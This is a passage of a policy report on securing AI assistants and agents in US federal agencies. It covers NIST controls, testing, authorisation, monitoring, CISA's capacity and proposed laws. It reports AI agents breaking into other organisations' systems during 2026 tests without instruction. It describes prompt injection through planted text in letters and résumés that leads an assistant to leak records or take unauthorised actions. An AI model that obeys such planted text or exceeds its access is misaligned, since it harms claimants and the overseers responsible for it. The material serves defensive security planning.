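SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, is less convincing. It is an enhancement, an optional strengthening of control SI-3, and isn't in the moderate baseline. NIST suggests checking incoming data for system-level commands, much as programs already check for SQL injection. This would catch a database command in a job applicant's résumé. It probably wouldn't catch a paragraph that reads like an office procedure, because the paragraph contains no command that ordinary software would recognise. That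 may not matter for a model that only produces a score. But one of the outline's two use cases is screening résumés, and a vendor could easily build such a tool on a language model, which might follow the paragraph as an instruction.

Five of the 11 worked controls are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six go beyond it. The outline also lists nearly 50 further candidates, from penetration testing to automatic voltage control for power equipment. NIST doesn't rewrite any of the 11 requirements. It proposes a value for a blank in one (RA-5) and explanatory discussion for all of them. An agency that already follows the baseline would therefore get six new requirements and a lot of advice on interpreting the five it already follows. This makes the overlay easy to adopt, but a hurried office could claim to follow it while ignoring the advice, which contains most of the AI content.

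NIST also assumes that organizations using the overlays have a working cybersecurity programme and have already put the moderate baseline in place. It has asked for comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it. The assumption fits most federal offices better than it does a small clinic or a town council.

### The Cyber AI Profile

The overlays cover the controls on one system, while NIST's Cyber AI Profile is for people planning security across an organisation. Megas and colleagues based it on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The preliminary draft goes through the outcomes under each function and adds separate notes for Secure (protecting AI), Defend (defending with AI) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). The security officer could use the Secure notes to check for anything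 the office has forgotten, such as a plan for switching the assistant off, and then look in SP 800-53 for the relevant control.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and three changes it favours would affect an office like this one. The draft gave each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). Commenters found the scheme unclear, and in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the 28 April session NIST favours dropping it, partly because priorities differ between industries. That is sensible for a document meant to serve both restaurants and power grids, but an overworked security officer would lose an official ranking to show whoever controls the budget. NIST also considered the effect on budgets, but its worry was that a low ranking could make it harder to get money for something an organisation badly needs.

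The draft also uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever NIST found nothing special about AI. Some commenters objected that the phrase could hide differences, since language models face prompt attacks and theft of their weights. NIST prefers to replace it with a statement that it identified no AI-specific considerations. The new wording is more accurate because it doesn't imply that ordinary practice is enough. Ordinary practice is enough in some cases, such as encrypting model weights, which NIST says is no different from encrypting other stored data.

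Commenters asked for advice on agents, ranging from a few additions to a new section. NIST prefers to add notes to selected outcomes, so that this advice stays with the rest. An office that wants only the advice on agents will have to search the draft's tables, which already fill about 70 pages.

The Profile isn't finished either. NIST's (2026) slides for the 28 April session list an initial public draft and a third workshop after the preliminary draft, and a second public draft with a question mark beside it.

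### The manual, the training data and the vendor

The assistant's answers depend on the claimants' letters, the office's manual and the data the vendor used to train the model. On 22 May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on protecting such data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the advice builds on earlier joint guidance about deploying AI systems securely.

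The agencies concentrate on three risks: a compromised data supply, deliberately poisoned data, and data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually becomes less like the data it was trained on. For example, a fraud-scoring model trained before a change in the benefit rules might start to flag honest claims. Drift can happen without an attacker, but it can look a lot like slow poisoning, so whoever investigates a drop in accuracy should consider both.

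The recommended safeguards include encryption, digital signatures, secure storage and records of where data came from. The benefits office could easily apply them to its manual. A senior official would sign each approved version, and the code would not load any page whose signature didn't match. Someone who altered the stored file would then achieve nothing unless he could also sign it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that federal agencies "are encouraged" to review the guidance, so an office could ignore it without breaking any rule.

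The office can't sign or inspect the vendor's training data, but it can ask how the vendor protected that data. SP 800-218A is a good source of questions. Biden's 2023 order on AI called for this companion to NIST's secure software framework, which stayed in place after the order was revoked. It identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security and describes good practices for protecting them. The office might ask who can change the weights, how the vendor checks training data and whether it keeps a record of each model's origin. NIST plans to map the practices in SP 800-218A to the controls in SP 800-53 if resources allow. Until it does, the security officer will have to decide which answers satisfy which controls.

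### Testing

Assessors then check whether the controls work. For a moderate system, they have to be independent of the people who run it. Following NIST's testing guide, SP 800-53A, they examine documents, interview staff and test the system. They then mark each part of a control as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

To check least privilege, an assessor could read the list of permissions for the assistant's account, ask the programmer how the search tool uses it, and log in as the assistant and try to open a record from a different case. The login test gives a clear answer because the database either blocks every attempt or doesn't.

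Tests of the model itself are less conclusive. Suppose that an assessor sends 100 hostile letters and the assistant resists them all. In Gray Swan's contest, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on the most resistant model. If the office's assistant had the same weakness and each letter were an independent attempt, the chance that it would pass the test anyway is:

0.995^100 ≈ 0.61

It would pass about three times in five. The assessor would need to send about 600 letters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of letter the assessor thought of, and a determined attacker may think of others. Reporting the number of attempts and failures would be more honest than marking the control "satisfied".

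The table applies these steps to the main threats to the assistant. The codes refer to SP 800-53 controls, but their match to these threats is inferred because NIST hasn't published an overlay for generative assistants. The last column shows what comes from NIST's drafts, and everything else in each row, including the threat, is inferred.

| Threat | Control | What a tester checks | What risk remains | What comes from NIST |
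|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter makes the assistant look up another claimant | AC-6, least privilege: the account can open only the current case | Log in as the assistant and request a second record | The letter can still distort the reply to its own sender | Limiting accounts to particular data (NIST) |
| A letter makes the assistant send or change something | Approval by a clerk before any high-risk action | Try to post a letter without approval; see whether the clerk is shown the real letter and address | A tired clerk approves without reading | Extra checks before high-risk actions (NIST) |
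| Someone alters the manual | CM-5, limits on who may make changes | Log in as an ordinary clerk and try to edit a page | An authorised editor makes a mistake or acts dishonestly | The control, as a candidate for the predictive overlay (NIST) |
| A new model version behaves differently | CM-4, study of a change's effects before making it | Ask for the records of the last update and repeat the test letters | Rare faults and hidden backdoors | Including model behaviour in the study (NIST) |
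| An outside package has a known flaw | RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Compare the scanner's list with what is installed | Flaws that nobody has reported yet | The control and the timing of scans (NIST) |
| Private details appear in a reply | SI-15, filtering of outputs | Add invented claimants to a test database and try to extract their details | The assistant paraphrases a detail and the filter misses it | The control, as a candidate for the predictive overlay (NIST) |
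| Nobody can reconstruct an attack | AU-2, event logging, including prompts, retrieved text and tool requests | Run a test attack, then ask someone else to explain it from the logs | The logs become another store of private data | The list of what to log (NIST) |
| A flood of long letters stops the service | SC-5, protection against denial of service, with a limit on requests | Send a burst of long letters in a test copy | The vendor's own servers fail | The control (NIST) and the limit (NIST) |

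The first and third rows leave comparatively little risk because ordinary code enforces those controls and the model cannot influence them. The control in the sixth row is much weaker, since a filter can recognise a nine-digit Social Security number but will struggle to catch a sentence saying that the claimant's sister also gets disability payments.

### Deciding whether to run it

The assessors' report goes to an authorising official, a senior manager who decides whether to accept the remaining risk for the agency. The official also gets the system security plan and a list of unfixed weaknesses, with a planned date for fixing each. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. Approval usually has a time limit, unless the agency monitors the system closely enough to keep renewing its decision.

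The decision on the drafting assistant is fairly easy. If the database blocks requests for other people's records and a clerk reads every reply, a successful prompt injection will mostly produce a bad draft. The official could reasonably approve the assistant on condition that it gets no new tools without another review.

Letting the assistant change addresses and post letters is a different matter, and here the official can turn to advice that CISA (2026) released on 1 May with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks of agents into five groups:

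- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker impersonates it.
- Design and configuration: for example, an add-on that nobody has checked brings excessive permissions with it.
- Behaviour: the agent acts in ways that its owner didn't intend.
- Structure: a fault in one component spreads to others.
- Accountability: nobody can establish who or what was responsible for an action.

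The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, with strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and human oversight. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, they also advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and would ideally limit them to low-risk tasks that don't involve it.

If the official took that literally, the assistant would never post a payment history. She doesn't have to, because the guidance is advice, but it comes from the government's own security agencies, and she would need a good explanation if she set it aside and something went wrong. As a compromise, she could let the assistant post only a standard acknowledgement, containing nothing from the claimant's record, to the address already on file, and have a clerk approve everything else. After several months of logs, the office would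 know whether the assistant makes mistakes with the easy letters before letting it send harder ones.

Starting small also makes sense because an office can't calculate the risks in advance, but it can limit the harm they could cause. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the guidance as concluding that the combined risks become "increasingly difficult to predict, observe, and contain" as agents gain authority.

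### Monitoring

After the official approves the system, the office has to keep checking that the controls work and that it is still the same system. Small changes to ordinary software usually have small effects that programmers can trace, but NIST warns in its outline that minor changes to a predictive system's configuration can significantly alter what the model does. The same is true of assistants. For example, a sentence added to the standing instructions to make replies friendlier might also make the assistant more likely to follow commands in a letter.

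The office could keep its test letters and send them again after every change to the model, instructions, manual or scanning package. This is easy to automate. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes, because a vendor can replace a rented model overnight and the office can't retest after a change it doesn't know about. Updates to packages with known flaws also have to meet CISA's deadlines, and the office could use the test letters to check quickly whether an urgent patch had broken anything.

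The office also needs a plan for when an attack succeeds. In the May essay, NIST suggests writing instructions in advance for prompt injection, stolen credentials and unintended actions, with a quick way to disable an agent's identity and suspend its tools. It also suggests testing that the fix worked before switching the agent back on. At the benefits office, a clerk who notices a strange letter should be able to have the posting tool turned off within minutes, without waiting for somebody to find the cause. Clerks would go back to posting letters themselves, which they should probably practise occasionally.

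### Where existing controls fit badly

Much of SP 800-53 works for AI without trouble. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) that existing practices such as access controls, monitoring and encryption could reduce many of the risks to AI data. But it singled out poisoned training data as a poor match, because stopping it requires ways of filtering data that existing measures don't cover well. Signing the benefits manual has the same limit as hashing a web page, since a signature doesn't prove that the text was correct when the official approved it.

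Controls on input have a similar problem. SI-10, which requires a system to check its input, works well when valid entries have a known form. For example, a program can reject a date of birth with 14 digits. A claimant's letter has no fixed form, and the office can't reject every letter that contains an instruction, because legitimate requests such as "please send my payments to my new address" are instructions too. In the May essay, NIST recommends treating all outside content as untrusted and putting a strict check before any sensitive action. This is better advice than trying to remove instructions from the letters, but it means the office must rely on its controls on tools instead of its input control.

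Those controls have limits too. Agencies usually grant access by role, so an assistant that handles everyone's mail gets access to everyone's record. A tester could still mark least privilege as satisfied. NIST's essay favours narrower permissions that expire. The office could open one claimant's record to the assistant when a clerk starts a case and close it when she finishes. That would prevent most of the damage from a hostile letter, but an old records database may not be able to grant access one case at a time, and replacing it could cost far more than the assistant.

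SP 800-53 also calls for an agency to look for weaknesses and fix them by a set date. A missing patch belongs on the list of unfixed weaknesses that goes to the authorising official. A model's tendency to follow planted text doesn't, because nobody can promise when it will be fixed. The office would do better to record it as a permanent risk than to leave it out, which would be misleading, or to list it with a date that it keeps postponing. Recording which controls limit the damage would also let anyone who later wants to loosen one see why it is there.

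## Do the agencies have the means to carry the policy out?

The benefits office can limit its assistant's search tool without outside help, but it relies on others for warnings about new flaws, advice on agents and help after an attack. Much of that is CISA's job, and CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. Even so, the agencies have met or nearly met the deadlines in Executive Order 14409 that outsiders can check. They did so mostly by issuing documents and announcing programmes, which takes fewer people than running the programmes.

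### Results against deadlines

The table shows where things stood in early December 2026. The last row comes from the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which officials expected to carry out within a year.

| Duty | Due | What is publicly known | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the most sensitive networks (Committee on National Security Systems) | 2 July | Trump reorganised their protection in June; the committee's own steps are unclear | Partly reported |
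| Defend the War Department's systems | 2 July | The order requires no public account | Unknown |
| Directives for civilian agencies (CISA) | 2 July | Directive on urgent patches, 10 June | Done early |
| AI-enabled defensive tools (CISA) | 2 July | CISA promised agencies access to an AI platform in June | Started, results unreported |
| Security tools for states, hospitals and utilities (CISA) | 2 July | The White House says Gold Eagle widens access to advanced models | Partly reported |
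| Clearinghouse for software flaws (Treasury) | 2 July | Gold Eagle, 14 July | Done 12 days late |
| Search for grant money (OMB) | 2 July | The order requires no public account | Unknown |
| More hiring of cybersecurity specialists (Office of Personnel Management) | 1 August | Nearly 500 engineers hired, specialists not counted separately | Unclear |
| Classified tests and a threshold for models (Treasury, NSA, CISA) | 1 August | OpenAI has submitted a model for review | Probably done, secret |
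| Voluntary framework for early access (Treasury, NSA, CISA) | 1 August | An official said in early August that it was final | Reported done, unpublished |
| AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information on AI threats | About July 2026 | Draft memo in February | Apparently unfinished |

An agency marked "Unknown" in the table may still have done its task. OMB only had to work out whether any grant programme had suitable money, and it could have done that in a one-page internal memo. The hiring figure is hard to interpret because the Tech Force, which recruits engineers from private companies, already existed when Trump signed the order, so some of the 500 probably joined before then.

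The delay to the clearinghouse did little harm. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that the White House declined to name the companies taking part. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* described the Treasury, CISA and the War Department as jointly managing Gold Eagle.

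The White House said that Gold Eagle uses "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". That suggests it came with no new money, and CISA has to do part of the work with a reduced staff. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems a fair early judgement. The useful measure would be how many flaws companies fixed sooner because of Gold Eagle.

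### Unfinished work and secret work

The AI-ISAC appears to be unfinished. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Action Plan assigned the work of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that the plan for the centre was still "a pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timeline (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). Officials do not seem to have announced a launch since.

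Andersen said that the government wanted to avoid copying what companies already had, and to get the design right so that industry would not set up a parallel group later. The first concern is reasonable, because the six members of the Frontier Model Forum were already sharing information. The second came rather late, because a private body had launched under the same name four months earlier, with a webinar announced in AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). A hospital searching for the AI-ISAC could easily mistake the private body for the government's centre.

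By contrast, the administration says the framework for early access to powerful models is finished. An official confirmed this to CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not describe the contents. The evidence that it works in practice comes from outside the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part.

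In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who may read it among the unknowns. This matters for AI security because the order's only conditions for protecting a model are supposed to govern the government's access under this framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether its rules for guarding a company's weights are thorough or vague.

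Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the reviews mainly give the government a head start in understanding what new models can do, which could help it in both attack and defence. That is a reason to keep the tests and their results secret, but not the rules on who must do what.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and proposes a compromise modelled on export control. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which its export rules apply, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. For AI, it could publish a rough threshold of computing power or ability that triggers a review. A good threshold would be harder to set than one for key length because hacking ability has no single unit, but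 even an imperfect one would let developers know whether to expect a review.

NSPM-11 required the national security agencies to write AI security practices by 3 October, but the White House reviews that work before any publication. The lack of public information about these agencies is therefore weak evidence of whether they can carry out the policy.

### CISA's staff

Most of the public figures on CISA's staff losses come from the press. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* traces the best-known figure, about 1,000 departures or nearly a third of the workforce, to a June 2025 Axios report that cited a former government official. About 600 of them took a buyout. According to an internal memo, virtually all of the agency's senior officials had left. By the end of 2025, CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and had reportedly moved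 some of its remaining staff to immigration enforcement.

The official numbers measure something slightly different. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would have eliminated 1,083 positions:

3,732 − 1,083 = 2,649

That is a 29% cut in posts, some of which may be vacant, so the proposal neither confirms nor contradicts the count of people who left. Better evidence comes from a later congressional hearing, on 19 November 2026, where CISA was said to have nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. None of these accounts cites an audit, but they agree closely enough that there is little doubt about the size of the loss.

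Six days after the hearing, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in "mission-critical" roles, expected more than 400 others in the coming months and no longer had to follow the usual hiring limits. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) describes the 200 as planned hires, but several other accounts of the same statement say they have already joined. Many of the 200 may be the prospective hires that DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026) described in September.

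The White House didn't give a total, so the size of the recovery depends on whether the hearing's figure already counted the new arrivals. If it did, 400 more people would leave CISA about 600 below its level of January 2025. If it didn't, the gap would be:

1,000 − 200 − 400 = 400

Both sums hold only if nobody else leaves. The plan roughly matches the estimate Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave in June, that CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, doubts that hiring them will be easy, because officials criticised the agency in public while pushing its people out.

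The effect of the losses on CISA's work is harder to judge. Andersen claimed in September 2025 that the agency remained highly functional, according to SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says*. A year later, as acting director, he said he cared more about having the right people in the right roles than about reaching a headcount. CISA's work in 2026 gives his case some support. The agency issued its patching directive three weeks early, co-published advice on AI agents and set up ANCHOR-CI, a new system of councils through which infrastructure operators advise the government (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

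A few capable people can write a directive, but carrying it out takes many more. Under BOD 26-04, agencies rely on CISA to answer three of the four questions about each flaw. If CISA is slow to notice that criminals are using a flaw in the benefits office's scanning package, the office may treat the repair as routine. When the office reports that a strange letter made its assistant leak a record, someone at CISA who knows what prompt injection is has to respond. The White House's hiring figures don't show how many of the new staff have that knowledge.

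Lisa Perdelwitz, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), worried that CISA might build programmes that are "simply administratively complete". IANS advises companies on security and recommended that they replace lost federal help with private sources, so it has an interest in making this criticism. But the concern is reasonable, because meeting a deadline doesn't show that a programme works. Her colleague Aaron Turner predicted that the remaining staff would have to use AI tools to evaluate AI models. That wouldn't necessarily be bad, as long as the tools were protected against instructions planted in the material they read.

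### A task force without CISA

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which news reports also call the White House's AI task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. If its 120-day deadline runs from the announcement, its report is due on 1 February 2027. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can extend the mandate or hand the work to another body, according to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*.

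One of the new group's tasks is to review how agencies learn of breaches, jailbreaks and other failures of AI systems, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). CISA was meanwhile finishing a regulation on reporting cyber incidents, Geller noted in September in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). Yet CISA does not appear to be part of the new group. Unless the two bodies coordinate, a water company could get one set of instructions for reporting an ordinary break-in and another for reporting a hijacked AI agent, even when both happened in the same incident.

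Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA runs the councils where those operators already meet the government, and a small utility is more likely to know its regional CISA adviser than anyone in the intelligence agencies. Months before the task force existed, Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy under President Obama, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats are changing and how industry is responding, but that it lacked "the bench strength" to take part.

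Daniel's remark can also be read as a defence of leaving CISA out. If the agency is short of experienced people, it may be better for them to work on federal networks than to attend meetings about a report. The force has other technical help, since Notizie.it lists the NSA among its members. It is also supposed to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Still, putting one CISA official on the force would take up very little of the agency's staff time.

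The administration has answered publicly in general terms. In November, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston cited the force and new appointments as part of a "whole-of-government approach" to cybersecurity. In her reported statement, she didn't explain why the agency that defends civilian networks has no named seat on the force.

The leadership around the force is also unsettled. Trump removed Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director in November, and Clayton is filling in while also running the intelligence community and the force. Order 14409 requires agencies to consult or work with the National Cyber Director on much of the work it orders, which is a heavy workload for someone with two other jobs. Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to the post, but she needs Senate approval. Meanwhile, the White House is moving its cyber teams under the National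 Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, with no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

### The security officers' working group

A less prominent group may matter more to the benefits office. On 14 October 2026 Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, announced that the council of agencies' chief security officers had formed a working group on AI security governance. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that the group is meant to think about making decisions with AI in the future and to make sure that agencies have a framework to govern these systems, so that they can make better decisions quickly now and move gradually towards machines dealing directly with other machines.

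The first purpose is to use AI for defence. The second could cover protecting AI applications, although "govern" might equally mean deciding which staff may use them. Only one of the council's four priorities mentions AI, and it also concerns using AI for defence, by putting it into security tools.

The group's clear advantage is that its members have to approve and defend real systems. They could agree on a common set of test letters for AI assistants, or a standard contract clause requiring vendors to announce model changes, without waiting for NIST's unfinished overlays. The council is also preparing its second government-wide incident response exercise. A scenario in which an assistant sends one claimant's records to another would quickly show which agencies know how to switch a tool off. Duffy announced no deadline or product in the remarks MeriTalk reported, so it is too early to expect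 results.

### How much can CAISI do?

Evidence about the capacity of CAISI, the testing centre now called CAISSI, is thin and indirect. The centre had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which shows that it can test models regularly, but not how many people did the work or how thorough it was. Companies choose whether to cooperate, so a larger staff would not by itself give the centre more models to test.

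The centre's tasks have grown faster than the public evidence that it can carry them out. It tests models, writes guidelines for agents and was supposed to help set up the AI-ISAC. The reported plan to move three of its officials to the White House could be a serious loss to a small centre, or it could give the centre's work more influence. Comparing the centre's staff and budget with its tasks would help to show which.

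## Should security for AI systems be required by law?

CAISI can test a company's model only if the company agrees. Federal law requires every agency, including the benefits office, to protect its own systems, but no general federal law requires companies that build or sell AI to secure it.

Firms mostly want security for AI systems to stay voluntary, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have led more members of Congress to disagree. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a letter in which ten House members, three of them Republicans, argued that companies' own evaluations and voluntary reports are not enough to protect banks, infrastructure and public systems. They pointed out that OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

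### The case for voluntary guidance

The trade associations that wrote to NIST wanted guidance that firms could adapt to their own risks. The best argument for this is that AI changes faster than law. At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology looked entirely different by then (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

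The recent history of AI security gives some support to the argument that laws can require defenses that later stop working. If Congress had ordered every vendor in 2023 to install a filter against planted instructions, companies might now be paying for filters that fail more than 90% of the time against attacks adapted to them. But the argument is much weaker for the software around the model. Computer scientists were already recommending least privilege in the 1970s, and a law that let an AI agent open only the records its task needs would have made sense in 2023 and would still make sense today.

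Firms also want the rules to depend on risk. In 2025, MeriTalk reported, the Alliance for Digital Innovation asked the government to concentrate on AI with a significant legal or safety effect on individuals and to exempt low-risk business uses. A chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, for example, does not need certification. However, a system's purpose is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with it. A benefits assistant that only drafts letters could easily count as low-risk because it makes no decisions about anyone, even though it can read payment histories. A risk-based rule should therefore depend on what a system can access as well as its purpose.

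Burlison also wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who now works at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the same hearing that the FTC could do more with its existing powers. According to White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, Chilson meant Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices and lets the commission investigate how developers protect data. Chilson argued that the break-ins trace back to the people who designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and started the runs, and that the law can require them to take reasonable care. If that proved too weak to prevent catastrophic harm, he would consider a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks.

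The FTC has the advantage that it could start right away, but it usually acts after the damage, one company at a time, and it has no power over a federal benefits office. It may also be less free to act than Chilson hopes. The 2025 AI Action Plan called for a review of the commission's investigations and orders to make sure they don't burden AI innovation. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told CyberScoop that this could give developers free rein to make harmful products.

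The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, has a clearer gap. It punishes people who intend to get into a computer without permission, and in many of the 2026 break-ins nobody told the agents to do that. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, suggested making developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. That might make developers more careful with tests, but it would be strange to apply it to a vendor whose assistant a claimant had hijacked, since the vendor may be one of the victims.

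### Promises without penalties

Under President Biden, CISA asked software makers to commit to secure-by-design principles. CyberScoop reported that some people praised the effort for getting the industry to agree on anything, while others dismissed the commitments as a "pinky promise" in place of regulation. The critics have a good point, because signing requires little new from companies that are already careful, and careless ones can decline to sign or sign and change nothing. A public promise may still help buyers, who can ask vendors how they have kept it, but few benefits offices would know what to ask.

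The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a more detailed promise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and tries to make sure that they don't break into other systems.
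- An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work, and sees that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies face no penalties and don't have to publish the audit results. Customers may therefore never learn that an auditor found a company's model weights poorly protected.

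The accord's defenders can say that it is already in place, while no federal law on the subject exists, and that it took far less than two or three years. Its structure is also familiar. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure told MeriTalk, in *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, that organisations already manage financial and cybersecurity risks this way, with internal controls, checks on those controls and accountability that reaches the board. He thought this approach would work only if auditors could see what data a company trained its model on, how the model changed and what it did in use.

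The comparison with finance is less favorable to the accord than it sounds. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress decided that companies and the accountants they paid could not be left to supervise each other, and in 2002 it created a board to inspect auditors. The accord has no such board. Auditors are a theme of Avani Desai's criticism in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, where she wrote of a "giant loophole". Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but it is still fair to ask who checks the auditors.

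If each company picks its own evaluator and method, a weak security audit can look the same as a strong one. One report that finds no weaknesses may be based on 100 attempted attacks, too few to reliably reveal a rare weakness, while another may be based on 100,000.

Most of the accord is about what powerful models might do to others, so it would do little to protect the benefits assistant even if every signatory kept its word. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told MeriTalk that agencies also need to think about the environment a model runs in, the data it can reach and what happens when something goes wrong. Illumio has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells tools for containing break-ins, which is roughly what he recommended. But he is right, because the signatories don't control the benefits office's search tool.

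### Purchasing and lawsuits

Congress could also use government purchasing to require security. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 9 September. Under the bill, NIST would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built it, watching for prompt injection and data theft, and cutting off its access. Agencies and federal contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents. Other organizations, such as shops and private hospitals, could treat the standards as voluntary.

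The advantage of requiring security through government contracts is that the government would be setting conditions on its own spending, and no company has to sell to it. But vendors have little reason to do more than sign a security clause if they expect no one to check their compliance, and in June 2025 Trump removed CISA's planned checks on software vendors' security promises.

Liability would reach companies that never sell to the government. It would also change the sums for the hosting company that had little reason to buy a $1 million safeguard, because a breach would cost it only $5 million and other people $45 million. If the victims could recover a share p of their losses, the company's expected saving from cutting the yearly risk by five percentage points would be:

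0.05 × ($5 million + p × $45 million)

This equals the $1 million cost when p is one third, so the company would buy the safeguard if it expected to pay for more than a third of the harm it caused others. Congress wouldn't have to decide which safeguard was best.

In practice p may be well below a third. Victims have to learn of the breach, trace it to the company and prove that the company was careless. Some of the organisations that AI models broke into during tests in 2026 never noticed, according to PYMNTS. Liability therefore works better if companies also have to report incidents. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told the December hearing that the government would have only a narrow view of private-sector incidents until CISA implemented the 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure operators to report them.

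A court would also need some idea of what a careful company does. The obvious source would be NIST's guidance, which is supposed to be voluntary.

### Do voluntary standards stay voluntary?

Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect. If NIST publishes a standard for agents, they expect courts to use it to judge whether a company was negligent, agencies to put it into purchasing requirements, and insurers to use it to decide whom to cover. A company could still ignore the standard, but it might lose lawsuits, contracts and insurance.

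Purchasing has already worked this way with SP 800-53, which binds cloud vendors through FedRAMP. The Stop Rogue AI Act would do the same for agents by statute. The other two parts are plausible, but Wallsten and Oh Lam cite no court case or insurance policy to support them. Insurers also know little about how often attackers hijack agents, so they may not yet know which safeguards justify a lower premium.

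If the Institute is right, trade associations that ask for voluntary guidance may end up with something close to a rule. An actual rule would at least come with a formal way to object, since federal agencies usually have to publish a draft regulation, respond to comments and defend the result in court. NIST takes comments too, but a small developer can't sue it over an insurer's decision to adopt its advice.

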